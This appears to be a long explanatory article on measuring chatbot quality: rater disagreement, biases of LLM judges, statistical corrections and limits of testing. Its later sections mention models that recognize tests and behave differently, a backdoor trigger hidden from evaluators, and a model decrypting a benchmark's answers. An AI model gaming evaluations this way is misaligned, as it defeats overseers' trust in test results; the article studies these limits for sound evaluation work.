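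Search researchers have known about rater disagreement since their first recorded attempt to test competing systems, in the 1950s. According to Saracevic, the test collapsed because two groups couldn't agree on which documents were relevant. Even after they considered each other's choices, their rate of agreement was only 30.9%. Later researchers avoided the problem by using one judge per query, but critics objected that a different judge might have produced different results.

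Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested this objection and made the best case for noisy labels. Two additional assessors relabeled up to 400 sampled documents for each of 49 queries from TREC's fourth test. On average, the assessors' sets of relevant documents overlapped by only 30%. Voorhees then ranked 33 search systems using the different sets of labels and compared the rankings. A second study, with new assessors from another institution, covered more than 13,000 documents and 74 systems and found an overlap of 33%.

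Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Five systems make ten pairs. Swapping two neighbors in a ranking reverses one pair and leaves the other nine in the same order, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

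*Consistency*, a slide from NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, gives a mean tau of 0.938 between system rankings based on different sets of labels. At that level, about 3% of pairs change order, which would be about 16 of the 528 pairs for 33 systems. Parry and colleagues cite a somewhat lower figure, 0.890, for Voorhees's work. NIST also reports similar results with other queries, measures and kinds of assessor, and when a group's labels replaced one person's.

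The rankings are so stable because errors that affect all systems alike mostly cancel out. A strict assessor lowers every system's score. Random mistakes don't favor any system, although they make the systems look more alike. Suppose one chatbot gives relevant replies 80% of the time and another 70%, and raters mislabel a random 15% of each chatbot's replies. The first scores 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71%, and the second scores 64%. The better chatbot still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from ten points to seven.

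Modern search tests differ from the ones Voorhees used, with shorter documents, four grades of relevance and no written description of what the user wants. Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment under these conditions, with two new raters for each of the 43 queries. Agreement was poor, with Fleiss' kappa ranging from 0.17 to 0.28 on the four grades and from 0.31 to 0.44 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not. Yet the average tau between the original ranking of systems and the new ones was 0.879 with only the new raters' labels, and 0.897 when the researchers drew randomly from both old and new labels, which means that about 5% or 6% of pairs of systems changed order.

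Lee and colleagues had raters score ten chatbots and found Fleiss' kappa values between 0.1 and 0.5. They called these values "seemingly unacceptably low", but they could still separate many of the chatbots with statistical significance. Raters who often disagree can therefore give a good answer when an evaluator only wants to know which of two very different chatbots gives more relevant replies.

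### Where this defense fails

The defense is much weaker for systems with similar scores, as Blender's narrow loss to ConvAI2 suggests. Random mistakes shrink the gap between systems, so the evaluator needs more labels to detect it. In the example above, the evaluator would need about 2.4 times as many replies to detect the seven-point gap with the same confidence as the original ten-point one.

More labels may not help if the best systems already match the raters. Parry and colleagues used their new raters' labels to rank the documents, as if the raters were search systems, and scored these rankings against the original labels. The best human ranking had an nDCG of 0.81 for its top ten results, while the leading search systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. The researchers concluded that this test could no longer meaningfully distinguish the best systems from human judges. A system that scored well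 above 0.81 might only be better at reproducing the original assessors' preferences.

Rankings can also change when raters make mistakes that favor one kind of system. In the 2025 repetition, systems built on language models, or trained to imitate them, changed rank more than others. Parry and colleagues suspected that repeated development against the same test had fitted some systems to one set of opinions. This problem may be worse for chatbots, because developers often train them on human preferences. If the people who supplied the preferences and the people who rate the finished chatbot both like confident answers, training will make the chatbot's answers more confident and the raters will score them higher.

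Finally, a stable ranking doesn't justify an absolute claim. In the invented example, the better chatbot gave relevant replies 80% of the time but scored 71%. The new labels in the 2025 repetition generally lowered the systems' scores but changed their order little. A company that promises 95% relevant replies needs labels that are accurate as well as fair to competing chatbots.

Saracevic notes that changing assessors had little effect on the ranking of systems when researchers averaged over many queries, but could change the ranking on individual queries considerably. In a 2001 study, the ranking also changed when researchers counted only highly relevant documents. A hospital choosing a chatbot to answer questions about medicines shouldn't assume that a stable ranking over all kinds of conversation will hold for those questions.

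### Raters who agree and are wrong

Agreement is evidence of reliability, but raters who share a weakness can agree on the wrong label. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a reply's tone affects how many errors people notice in it.

The researchers began with 900 texts, mostly from language models, including article summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. One group of crowd workers marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and another rated its overall quality. Agreement, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer, which the researchers described as good. Raters can see a refusal at a glance but have to look up facts, which may explain why agreement on factual errors was the lowest here but some of the highest among Mendonça's trained annotators.

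Some of the texts were decoys that answered a different request. Raters scored the decoy below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, but they also marked the decoys as having more factual errors, apparently because irrelevant replies seemed less true.

In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five language models hidden instructions about style. One was to write a cautious and uncertain reply, and another was to write an authoritative and persuasive one. Others varied how complex the language was. Crowd workers again marked errors, in 1,500 replies. Since the instructions might also change how many errors the models made, the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 replies themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

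| Style of reply | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In every style, the crowd workers found factual errors in fewer replies than the researchers did, and the difference was largest for assertive replies. By the crowd workers' labels, assertive replies were the most accurate and cautious ones the least, the reverse of the researchers' order. The researchers noted that cautious replies tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

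The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages are consistent with errors in 14 of 57 assertive replies and 6 of 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing for. It is therefore uncertain whether the assertive replies contained more errors. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much harder to explain by chance, and it would mean that crowd workers missed most of the errors in assertive replies.

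Judgments of relevance were less affected. Neither assertiveness nor complexity significantly changed how well the crowd workers' estimates of irrelevance matched the researchers'. A rater can usually tell that a reply is off topic by comparing it with the request, but has to check other sources to find out that a confident statement is false. If a relevance label also covers correctness, as "related" did for the Qur'an chatbot, a confident tone could distort that label too.

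Tone may also influence overall ratings. Assertiveness and perceived quality were correlated at 0.68, though better replies may have sounded more assertive. Llama 2, which its developers had trained with human feedback on its own replies, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of perceived quality. Hosking and colleagues took this as evidence that such training increases assertiveness more than quality, but they considered it preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

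Adding more crowd workers wouldn't solve this problem, since people who trust confident statements will keep outvoting the few who check them. Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained, well-motivated annotators or combining labels more carefully. An evaluator can also write cautious and assertive versions of replies with known errors, plant them among the others, and count how many errors the raters catch in each version.

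## Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so evaluators have long wanted a program that could score replies instead. Early programs compared each reply with a human-written reference. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases they share. Suppose the user asks, "What did you want to drink?" and the reference is "I was thinking about getting a soda." The reply "Just some water, please" answers the question but shares no words with the reference, while "I was thinking about getting a divorce" matches six of its seven words. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016), Liu, Lowe and colleagues found that such scores correlated very weakly with human ratings of replies on Twitter, and not at all with ratings of replies in technical support chats.

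Researchers then trained programs to imitate human ratings. One was ADEM, trained on ratings that Lowe and colleagues had collected for Twitter replies. *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) describes later tests in which ADEM gave inappropriate scores to several kinds of deliberately corrupted replies.

A judge model needs no special training. The evaluator writes instructions for a general-purpose language model, which can then score replies on any quality the evaluator can describe. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, credits two projects from 2023, MT-Bench and G-Eval, with helping to establish the method.

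### One judge call

For *NormasTCU* (2026), Fernandes, Castro and colleagues had four auditors and three language models grade how relevant Brazilian legal documents were to search queries. The table below adapts their three grades to the earlier ibuprofen question. The rest of the call is invented.

| Part of the call | Content |
|---|---|
| Rubric | 2, relevant: directly answers the question with enough information. 1, partially relevant: on the subject, but doesn't fully meet the need. 0, irrelevant: doesn't address the subject. |
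| User's message | "Is ibuprofen safe with my blood pressure tablets?" |
| Chatbot's reply | "Ibuprofen is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug." |
| Output format | One sentence of reasoning, then a grade |
| Judge's output | "The reply names the drug's class but doesn't address safety. Grade: 1" |
| Recorded score | 1 |

The evaluator repeats the call for every reply, then averages the scores or counts how many replies got each grade. Under this rubric, the false reply "Yes, that's perfectly safe" would probably get a 2, since it answers the question directly and the rubric doesn't include accuracy.

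Small changes to the prompt can affect the results. Fernandes and colleagues ran each model with and without a request to give a reason before the grade. Asking for a reason hardly changed how far the models' grades were from the auditors', but it generally made the resulting rankings of search systems more accurate.

An evaluator can also average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability that the judge model assigns to it before it writes one. This weighted score can separate replies that would otherwise tie. If grades 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, the most likely grade is 1, while the weighted score is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2.

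### How well judges match people

Judge models agree only modestly with people about individual documents, yet their grades often rank search systems in nearly the same order as human grades do. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) had a model write a rubric covering intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness, and had other models use it to grade search results from 0 to 3. The first two columns of figures show agreement with human grades, measured by kappa. The last shows how closely system rankings based on Llama 3.3 70B's grades matched those based on human grades.

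| Test | Kappa, all four grades | Kappa, top two grades against bottom two | Correlation between system rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| TREC 2020 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LLMJudge, from TREC 2023 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

In the Brazilian study, weighted kappa between a judge model and an auditor ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.55 to 0.73 between two auditors. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses, so these values aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested Jev, a cheaper model that returns decisions instead of text. Its weighted kappas against expert grades were 0.52 and 0.65 on two collections, and Kendall's tau between the system rankings was 0.90 to 0.93.

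Both results can be true because mistakes that affect every system alike barely change a ranking, as is also the case with human raters. In the Brazilian study, the combined human grades marked 63% of documents irrelevant, while GPT-5 mini marked only about 26%. When the model was asked for reasons, its ranking still had a tau of 0.90 on nDCG, the measure that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the list.

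The agreement depended on the measure, though. With reasons, the three models' rankings had taus of 0.90 to 0.92 on nDCG, but 0.83 to 0.87 on precision, the share of the top ten documents that are relevant. Precision counts every document above a threshold equally, so a judge that rates many irrelevant documents above the threshold can change it a lot. This matters for chatbots because the share of replies that a judge calls relevant is closer to precision than to nDCG.

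On the LLMJudge test, Dewan and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.34 when they ranked systems by how early the first relevant document appeared. They also found lower correlations on individual queries than on averages. Eight of the fifteen systems in the Brazilian study were versions of the same keyword search method, so its taus may not hold for a more varied group.

People don't always do better than judge models. Rankings based on the individual grades of two of the four auditors had taus of 0.54 on nDCG, lower than those of all the judge models. But those two auditors had left 87 and 99 of the 812 documents ungraded, which probably lowered their taus.

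### Generous judges and strict ones

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested four small open models on search results from TREC 2019 and 2020. On a four-grade scale, the models gave 45% to 67% of passages a higher grade than the human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% a lower one. Most errors were mild. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often rated it marginally or moderately relevant.

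The models' confidence was little help in finding these errors. On the 2019 test, Gemma, a Google model, assigned its chosen grade an average probability of 0.987 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.989 when it wrongly did. An evaluator who sent only the low-confidence cases to people for review would therefore miss most of the mistakes.

Other judges are too strict. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) asked three models whether Wikipedia articles were relevant to a query. The table shows their results on a 2009 collection. Search systems had ranked the irrelevant articles highly, which made them fairly hard to reject.

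| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% |

Llama accepted most irrelevant articles, while the two GPT models rejected about two in five relevant ones. The same model can also tend to grade higher than experts on one collection and lower on another. In Fernandes and Pereira's results, Jev graded 283 Brazilian audit documents higher than the experts did and 84 lower. On a collection of legislative proposals, it graded 1,265 higher and 1,618 lower. An evaluator therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to measure the judge's errors on the kind of material it will score.

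### What judges respond to

A judge can reach the right grade for a poor reason, such as finding the user's words in the reply. To test this, Yu and colleagues added one sentence to the start of passages that people and the models had called irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version said that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size, which answers the query without using its words. Another listed "goldfish" and "grow" as examples of words, and a third repeated the query.

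The models often gave an irrelevant passage the top grade when it repeated the query, and Gemma did so for most passages. Mistral and Qwen did so less often. When the passage instead contained a sentence that answered the query, it usually received a middle grade. Yu and colleagues took this as a failure to recognize relevance without the query's words, but a middle grade seems reasonable for a passage with one useful sentence and nothing else on the subject.

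Saha and colleagues looked for poor reasons by asking models to copy out the relevant parts of articles that people had judged relevant. They then compared these extracts with the passages that human assessors had highlighted. In one setup, GPT-4.1 mini's extracts contained 81% of the highlighted text on average, but only 58% of the extracted text had been highlighted. Llama did worse, and copied out more than half of the article in about 81% of cases. Both models had particular trouble when the relevant text was in several places.

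Some of the mismatch is expected, because two people wouldn't highlight exactly the same text either. The extracts also came from a different prompt than the relevance decisions, so they show what a model can find when asked, but not necessarily what led it to accept an article.

Vasselli and colleagues tested judges on deliberately bad replies. They used 100 casual conversations and 60 in which people discussed supplied facts, and made about 20 bad replies for each. Some were good replies with a label such as "teacher:" added. Others were stock phrases, scrambled sentences or repetitions of what someone had just said. The table gives the share of bad replies in the casual conversations that the judge failed to score below the good reply.

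| Judge | Added label | Stock phrase | Ungrammatical | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval, a trained evaluator | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% |
| Mixtral | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, weighted scores | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% |

The older judges made the most errors on replies that repeated the previous message. If someone has just asked, "What did you want to drink?", sending the same question back is on topic and grammatical but doesn't answer it. GPT-4o mostly avoided this error. It had trouble with added labels, possibly because of ties, since "teacher: I was thinking about getting a soda" can easily get the same whole-number score as the original reply. Weighted scores nearly eliminated this problem.

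Average agreement with people would not have revealed these differences. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had almost identical correlations with human ratings of overall quality in the casual conversations (0.51 each), but Mixtral was about three times as likely to miss an added label. GPT-4o's weighted scores were harder to fool than its direct ones but correlated slightly less well with human ratings. These judges date from 2022 to 2024, so newer ones may pass the same tests. An evaluator can check a new judge by planting similar replies, without needing human ratings.

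### Order, length and related models

The order in which a judge sees two replies can decide which one wins. Yu and colleagues showed their four models pairs of passages with different human grades, in both orders, and asked which passage was better. In 24% to 45% of pairs, the model changed its choice when the order changed. In about three-quarters of these cases, it had assigned a probability above 95% to each of the contradictory choices.

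When a model compared two passages twice and made the same choice both times, it picked the one humans had graded higher in 85% to 93% of cases. Running every comparison twice and counting contradictory choices as ties therefore removes many bad verdicts, but it doubles the number of calls and produces fewer decisions.

Length also affects judges' grades. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages, and kept only the versions that Gemini judged to have the same meaning. Shortening a passage consistently lowered its grade. Expanding it tended to raise low grades, but could lower high ones. Gemini may have missed cases where shortening removed a detail that answered the query, which would justify a lower grade.

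An evaluator who uses one language model to judge another also has to consider whether the two have similar tendencies, since the judge may favor text from related models. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Rohlfs and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Balog and colleagues that found no general preference for machine-written text, even within the same model family.

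The evidence that judge models grade alike is clearer. In the Brazilian study, which counted each combination of model and prompt as one judge, weighted kappa was 0.63 to 0.91 between judges, compared with 0.32 to 0.53 between judges and auditors. Two judges that agree may therefore be making the same mistake. Jev's results fit this pattern. Its kappas were 0.68 and 0.82 on the two collections with reference grades from language models, and 0.52 and 0.65 on the two with expert grades. Other differences between the collections could explain the gap, but the higher figures measure agreement with models, so they are weak evidence that Jev agrees with people.

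### Correcting for a judge's errors

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It needs the judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad replies it rejects. The replies that a judge accepts are a mixture of good ones and bad ones it failed to reject:

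observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 accepts 80% of a chatbot's replies, the true rate of acceptable replies is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. This judge's acceptance rate will be too high for any chatbot whose true rate is below about 89% and too low for any chatbot above that.

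The first equation also shows why a poor judge can rank systems correctly. Each extra point in the true rate raises the observed rate by sensitivity + specificity − 1 points, which is 0.55 here. A true gap of 10 points between two chatbots therefore appears as 5.5 points, but the better chatbot still scores higher.

Correcting the score makes it less precise. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 replies, and the evaluator estimated the judge's error rates from 100 good and 100 bad replies that people had labeled. The uncorrected 80% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' variance formula gives the corrected 73% a margin of about 9 points. If people had instead labeled 200 randomly chosen replies from the chatbot itself, without using a judge, the margin would have been about 6 points.

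On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' replies, none of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues examined would have given a more precise estimate than human labels alone for the same amount of human work. Under their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to have any chance of an advantage, even if it scores an unlimited number of replies. GPT-4.1 mini met the requirement on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

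An evaluator who compares chatbots using one sensitivity and one specificity for the judge assumes that it makes mistakes at the same rates on each chatbot's replies. That assumption fails if, for example, one chatbot's errors are harder to spot because it writes more confidently. In the next example, the judge accepts 95% of good replies from both chatbots, but rejects 60% of System A's bad replies and only 40% of System B's.

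| | True rate | Observed rate | Rate after the same correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% | 81% | 75% |
| System B | 70% | 85% | 81% |

System A is actually 5 points better than System B, but the judge scores System B about 3 points higher. The correction divides every difference by 0.55, which nearly doubles System B's false lead to 6 points.

Fiedler found large differences of this kind on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler measured judge quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 when judging math answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.67 when judging those from Qwen 2.5 7B. On their biology answers, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. Using shared error rates across models reversed one comparison, making the worse model look better with high apparent confidence. The judge's relation to Gemma 3 probably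 doesn't explain the difference in its scores, since Mistral Large, from another company, showed a similar difference on the biology answers (0.09 and 0.38).

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's quality separately on each system before applying a shared correction. If the quality differs, an evaluator can have people label a random sample of each system's replies and adjust for the judge's average error on that sample. For example, if the judge accepts 82% of the sample and people accept 74%, the evaluator subtracts 8 percentage points from that system's score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues warn that this method gives biased results when the sample has a different share of good replies from the full test, which can happen if the evaluator reuses labels from an earlier version of the chatbot.

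### Deciding whether a judge can replace people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether a judge would be at least as good a choice as hiring another person. Their test needs at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 items. Evaluators can use it to decide whether a judge is good enough, which no particular kappa value can establish.

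The evaluator leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge's labels or that rater's labels better match those of the remaining raters. Suppose two raters call a reply "related", a third calls it "partly related" and the judge calls it "related". When the third rater is left out, the judge wins because its label matches both remaining raters' labels and the third rater's matches neither. When the first rater is left out, the judge's label and the first rater's each match one of the remaining two. This is a tie, which counts as a win for both.

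This gives the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. The evaluator subtracts a small allowance from the person's share because human labels cost more. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than this reduced share, after a correction for running several tests. A judge that beats at least half of the people passes.

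Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, using six language models and four ways of prompting them. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. Most may still have failed, and an evaluator who tries many combinations should confirm the best one on new items.

Large projects rarely have every annotator label the same items, and *AltRA-Test* (2026) does not require it. The test repeatedly draws several human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label and checks whether agreement within the group falls. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, language models passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

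Both tests can be easy to pass because they compare a judge with whichever people are available. When raters often disagree, a judge doesn't have to be very good to match one of them. A judge that overrates confident statements as much as crowd workers do could also pass, then repeat their mistakes throughout the evaluation. An evaluator should therefore check that the human labels are accurate before relying on a pass.

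### Rare failures and false alarms

Companies also use judge models to search for serious failures in their products, such as a chatbot that mishandles a student in crisis. The important measure is then precision, the share of flagged replies that really are failures, which depends heavily on how common failures are. Suppose a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 1% of good replies. If 1,000 of 10,000 replies are failures, it flags those and 90 good replies, so its precision is 92%. If only 10 are failures, the same judge flags those and about 100 good replies, so its precision is 9%.

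Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe false alarms from judge models at MagicSchool, whose AI products serve millions of messages from teachers and students each month. The judges check samples of past replies, separately from the real-time moderation that alerts teachers. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second model disagreed with 94% of those failures. After the company behind one judge model upgraded it, the share of replies that passed the factual accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to spend time establishing that the chatbots hadn't become less accurate.

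The team adjusted 21 judges, each checking for one kind of failure. It rewrote rubrics to ignore doubtful or isolated faults, chose the best model for each job and often required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. Requiring agreement removes random false alarms. It works less well on mistakes that a judge makes every time, and it can discard a real failure that one run misses.

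| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

The improvement is so large that some of it is surely real, but precision may be lower than 49% in live use. The test cases were synthetic, and the team had used the same cases to tune the judges. It also checked the flags from before the changes with fixed rules and some human review, but checked the later flags entirely by hand. Of the 43 real failures, 30 were broken or cut-off replies, which are easy to recognize. Without the flags for those two faults, precision would be 13 out of 58, or 22%.

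Adjusting a judge to raise fewer flags can make it miss failures, so Rohlfs and colleagues also wrote 570 examples of severe failures. The adjusted judges caught all of them. But the team had made these examples clear-cut and dropped borderline cases, so the result doesn't show how many subtler failures the judges now miss. Some judges also had few examples. A judge that catches all 12 of its examples could still have a true detection rate as low as about 74%.

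Planted errors can also show whether judges and other checks catch different failures. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with errors planted in AI agents' work on clinical tasks. A majority vote of judge models caught 87% of the errors, and a program with fixed rules caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, so the program caught most of the errors the judges missed. The benchmark's own grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

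The rule-based program checked 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted and flagged nine (1.5%). In those nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of the other 578 runs would raise about 29 false alarms, roughly three times the number of real faults.

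## From tested replies to untested ones

Even a perfectly accurate score describes only replies that a chatbot has already given. A company deciding whether to release the chatbot wants to know about the replies it will give next, so it has to rely on an inference:

1. The chatbot's replies in the test scored well.
2. Future conversations will resemble the tested ones.
3. The chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
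4. So its future replies will be good.

Some users can get terrible replies even if all three premises are true, because a small test can easily miss a rare failure. Replies in real conversations may also differ from the tested ones because the subject or language is different, or because the chatbot learned the test questions in training. Some models can recognize when they are being tested and act differently.

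### Failures too rare to show up

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in a share *p* of conversations, and one failure doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a single test conversation goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator who accepts a chance *q* of missing the problem entirely needs enough tests to make

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ q

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/q) / −ln(1 − p). When *p* is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly *p*, so the number of tests needed is about

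n ≈ ln(1/q) / p

If the chatbot fails in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of missing the failure, the evaluator needs about 30,000 tests. That number is ln(1/0.05), which is about 3, multiplied by 10,000.

| Failure rate | Tests needed, 5% chance of a miss | Tests needed, 1% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
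| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |

By the same formula, an evaluator who sees no failures in *n* tests can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A chatbot that passes 1,000 tests could still fail in about 3 of every 1,000 conversations. MagicSchool handles millions of messages a month, so even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 messages would expose users to hundreds of failures a month.

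Finding a failure also takes fewer tests than measuring how common it is. In 30,000 tests, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce three failures on average. But an evaluator who saw three failures could conclude only that the true rate was probably between about 1 in 48,000 and 1 in 3,400.

The calculation holds only if raters notice every failure. If they catch only half of the dangerous replies, the evaluator needs 60,000 tests instead of 30,000. A judge model could read that many replies, but when failures are this rare, nearly all of its flags would probably be false alarms.

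It also assumes that the tests are independent, which is harder to arrange than running many of them. The 151,872 answers in Innovating for the Public Good's voting study were enough in principle to catch a fault that affects 1 answer in 50,000. But they came from common questions, so the study could have missed a fault that appears only when someone asks an unusual one. Rewording the same ten questions thousands of times would have the same weakness.

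### Conversations unlike the tested ones

An evaluator can sometimes correct for a difference between the test and real use. In the voting study, chatbots failed to answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English. An evaluator who tested only in English would expect 14%, but would get about 23% if half the audience spoke Spanish. With results for both languages, the evaluator could weight them by the expected audience and predict the 23%. But weighting works only for kinds of conversation that the test includes in reasonable numbers.

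In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be about a kind of conversation that the test hardly includes. Two chatbots might give identical replies to almost every message, even though one is safe and the other behaves badly whenever a message has a certain feature, called the trigger. The trigger occurs in a share ε of test messages and a larger share δ of real ones.

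An evaluator who draws *m* messages at random from the test distribution has a (1 − ε)ᵐ chance of never drawing the trigger. In that case, the evaluator has no way to tell which chatbot is which. Srivastava proves that, however the evaluator estimates the risk in real use, the expected error for at least one of the two chatbots is at least

(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here *L* is how much worse the replies to trigger messages are, on a scale from 0 to 1, so δL is the difference in risk between the chatbots. The 4 is there because an evaluator with no evidence picks the wrong chatbot half the time, and each wrong pick causes an error of at least half the difference.

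For example, suppose the trigger occurs in 1 test message in 10,000 but in half of real ones, and the unsafe chatbot always replies badly to it. The true rate of bad replies is then either 0% or 50%. With 1,000 tests, the formula gives a minimum error of about 11 percentage points. The evaluator would do worse than this minimum, because the safest estimate after a clean test would be about 24%, which is about 24 points too high for the safe chatbot and 26 too low for the unsafe one. With 30,000 tests, the minimum drops to about 0.6 points, because the evaluator would almost certainly have tested a message with the trigger.

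These worst-case results show that a clean test can't rule out a chatbot like the unsafe one, but they don't show that any real chatbot is like it. They also depend on the strong assumptions that the unsafe chatbot gives no sign of its flaw on ordinary messages and that the evaluator has no sample of real use.

In Srivastava's examples, a company tests a self-driving car on roads with very little snow and sells it to someone in a snowy region, or tests a chatbot on few toxic messages when some of its users write almost nothing else. But an evaluator who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. The formula covers only evaluators who keep sampling from the original test distribution, so it matters most for triggers nobody has thought of.

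Evaluators can also choose each message in light of earlier replies. Srivastava shows that this doesn't help if trigger messages are scattered among all possible messages without a pattern. But such triggers would, on average, be just as rare in real use, so the minimum error is much smaller. For triggers to be common in use but hidden from a searching evaluator, Srivastava has to assume something like a secret key, which lets whoever runs the finished system produce trigger messages that the evaluator can't feasibly guess. Someone could deliberately sabotage a model this way, but an ordinary gap in a chatbot's abilities is unlikely to work like this.

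### Tests that have leaked

Evaluators want test questions that the chatbot hasn't seen, but language models learn from so much of the web that even their developers often can't be sure which questions are new to them. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the answers during the test. For example, people have posted answers to BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information online, in academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers.

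A chatbot can score high on a leaked test because it is good or because it has memorized the answers. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks when the score still accurately estimates performance in real use. In the main theorem, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs on the test set and assumes nothing about how the developer trained the model or whether the training data included the test. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is then possible only if a small set of inputs covers most of what users will ask.

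Talwar's example is a chatbot in a transit agency's app. Many users will ask, "How much is a monthly pass?" The question probably appears on many websites, so an evaluator who wanted only unseen questions would remove it. Talwar argues that removing it would be counterproductive, because users need the right price whether or not the chatbot memorized it.

Suppose 50 questions make up 90% of what the app's users ask. If the chatbot answers all 50 correctly, it will be right at least 90% of the time, even if it memorized those answers and can't answer anything else. The evaluator would have to test it again when the fares change. Now suppose users of a general chatbot almost never send the same message twice. A model that had memorized answers to 1,000 test messages could answer all of them perfectly and every other message badly, and still score the same as a good model.

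Talwar calls a distribution of inputs "amenable" if a finite list can cover nearly all of it. The definition uses the chance that a random input is missing from the best list of a given length. Any collection of typed messages is amenable if the list is long enough, so the practical question is how quickly this chance falls as the list grows. It falls quickly for single words. Talwar cites an analysis of Reddit posts containing 3.46 million distinct words, in which 1,000 words accounted for nearly three-quarters of all word occurrences and 10,000 for nearly 93%. A moderate number of words might therefore be enough to test a program that reads English aloud.

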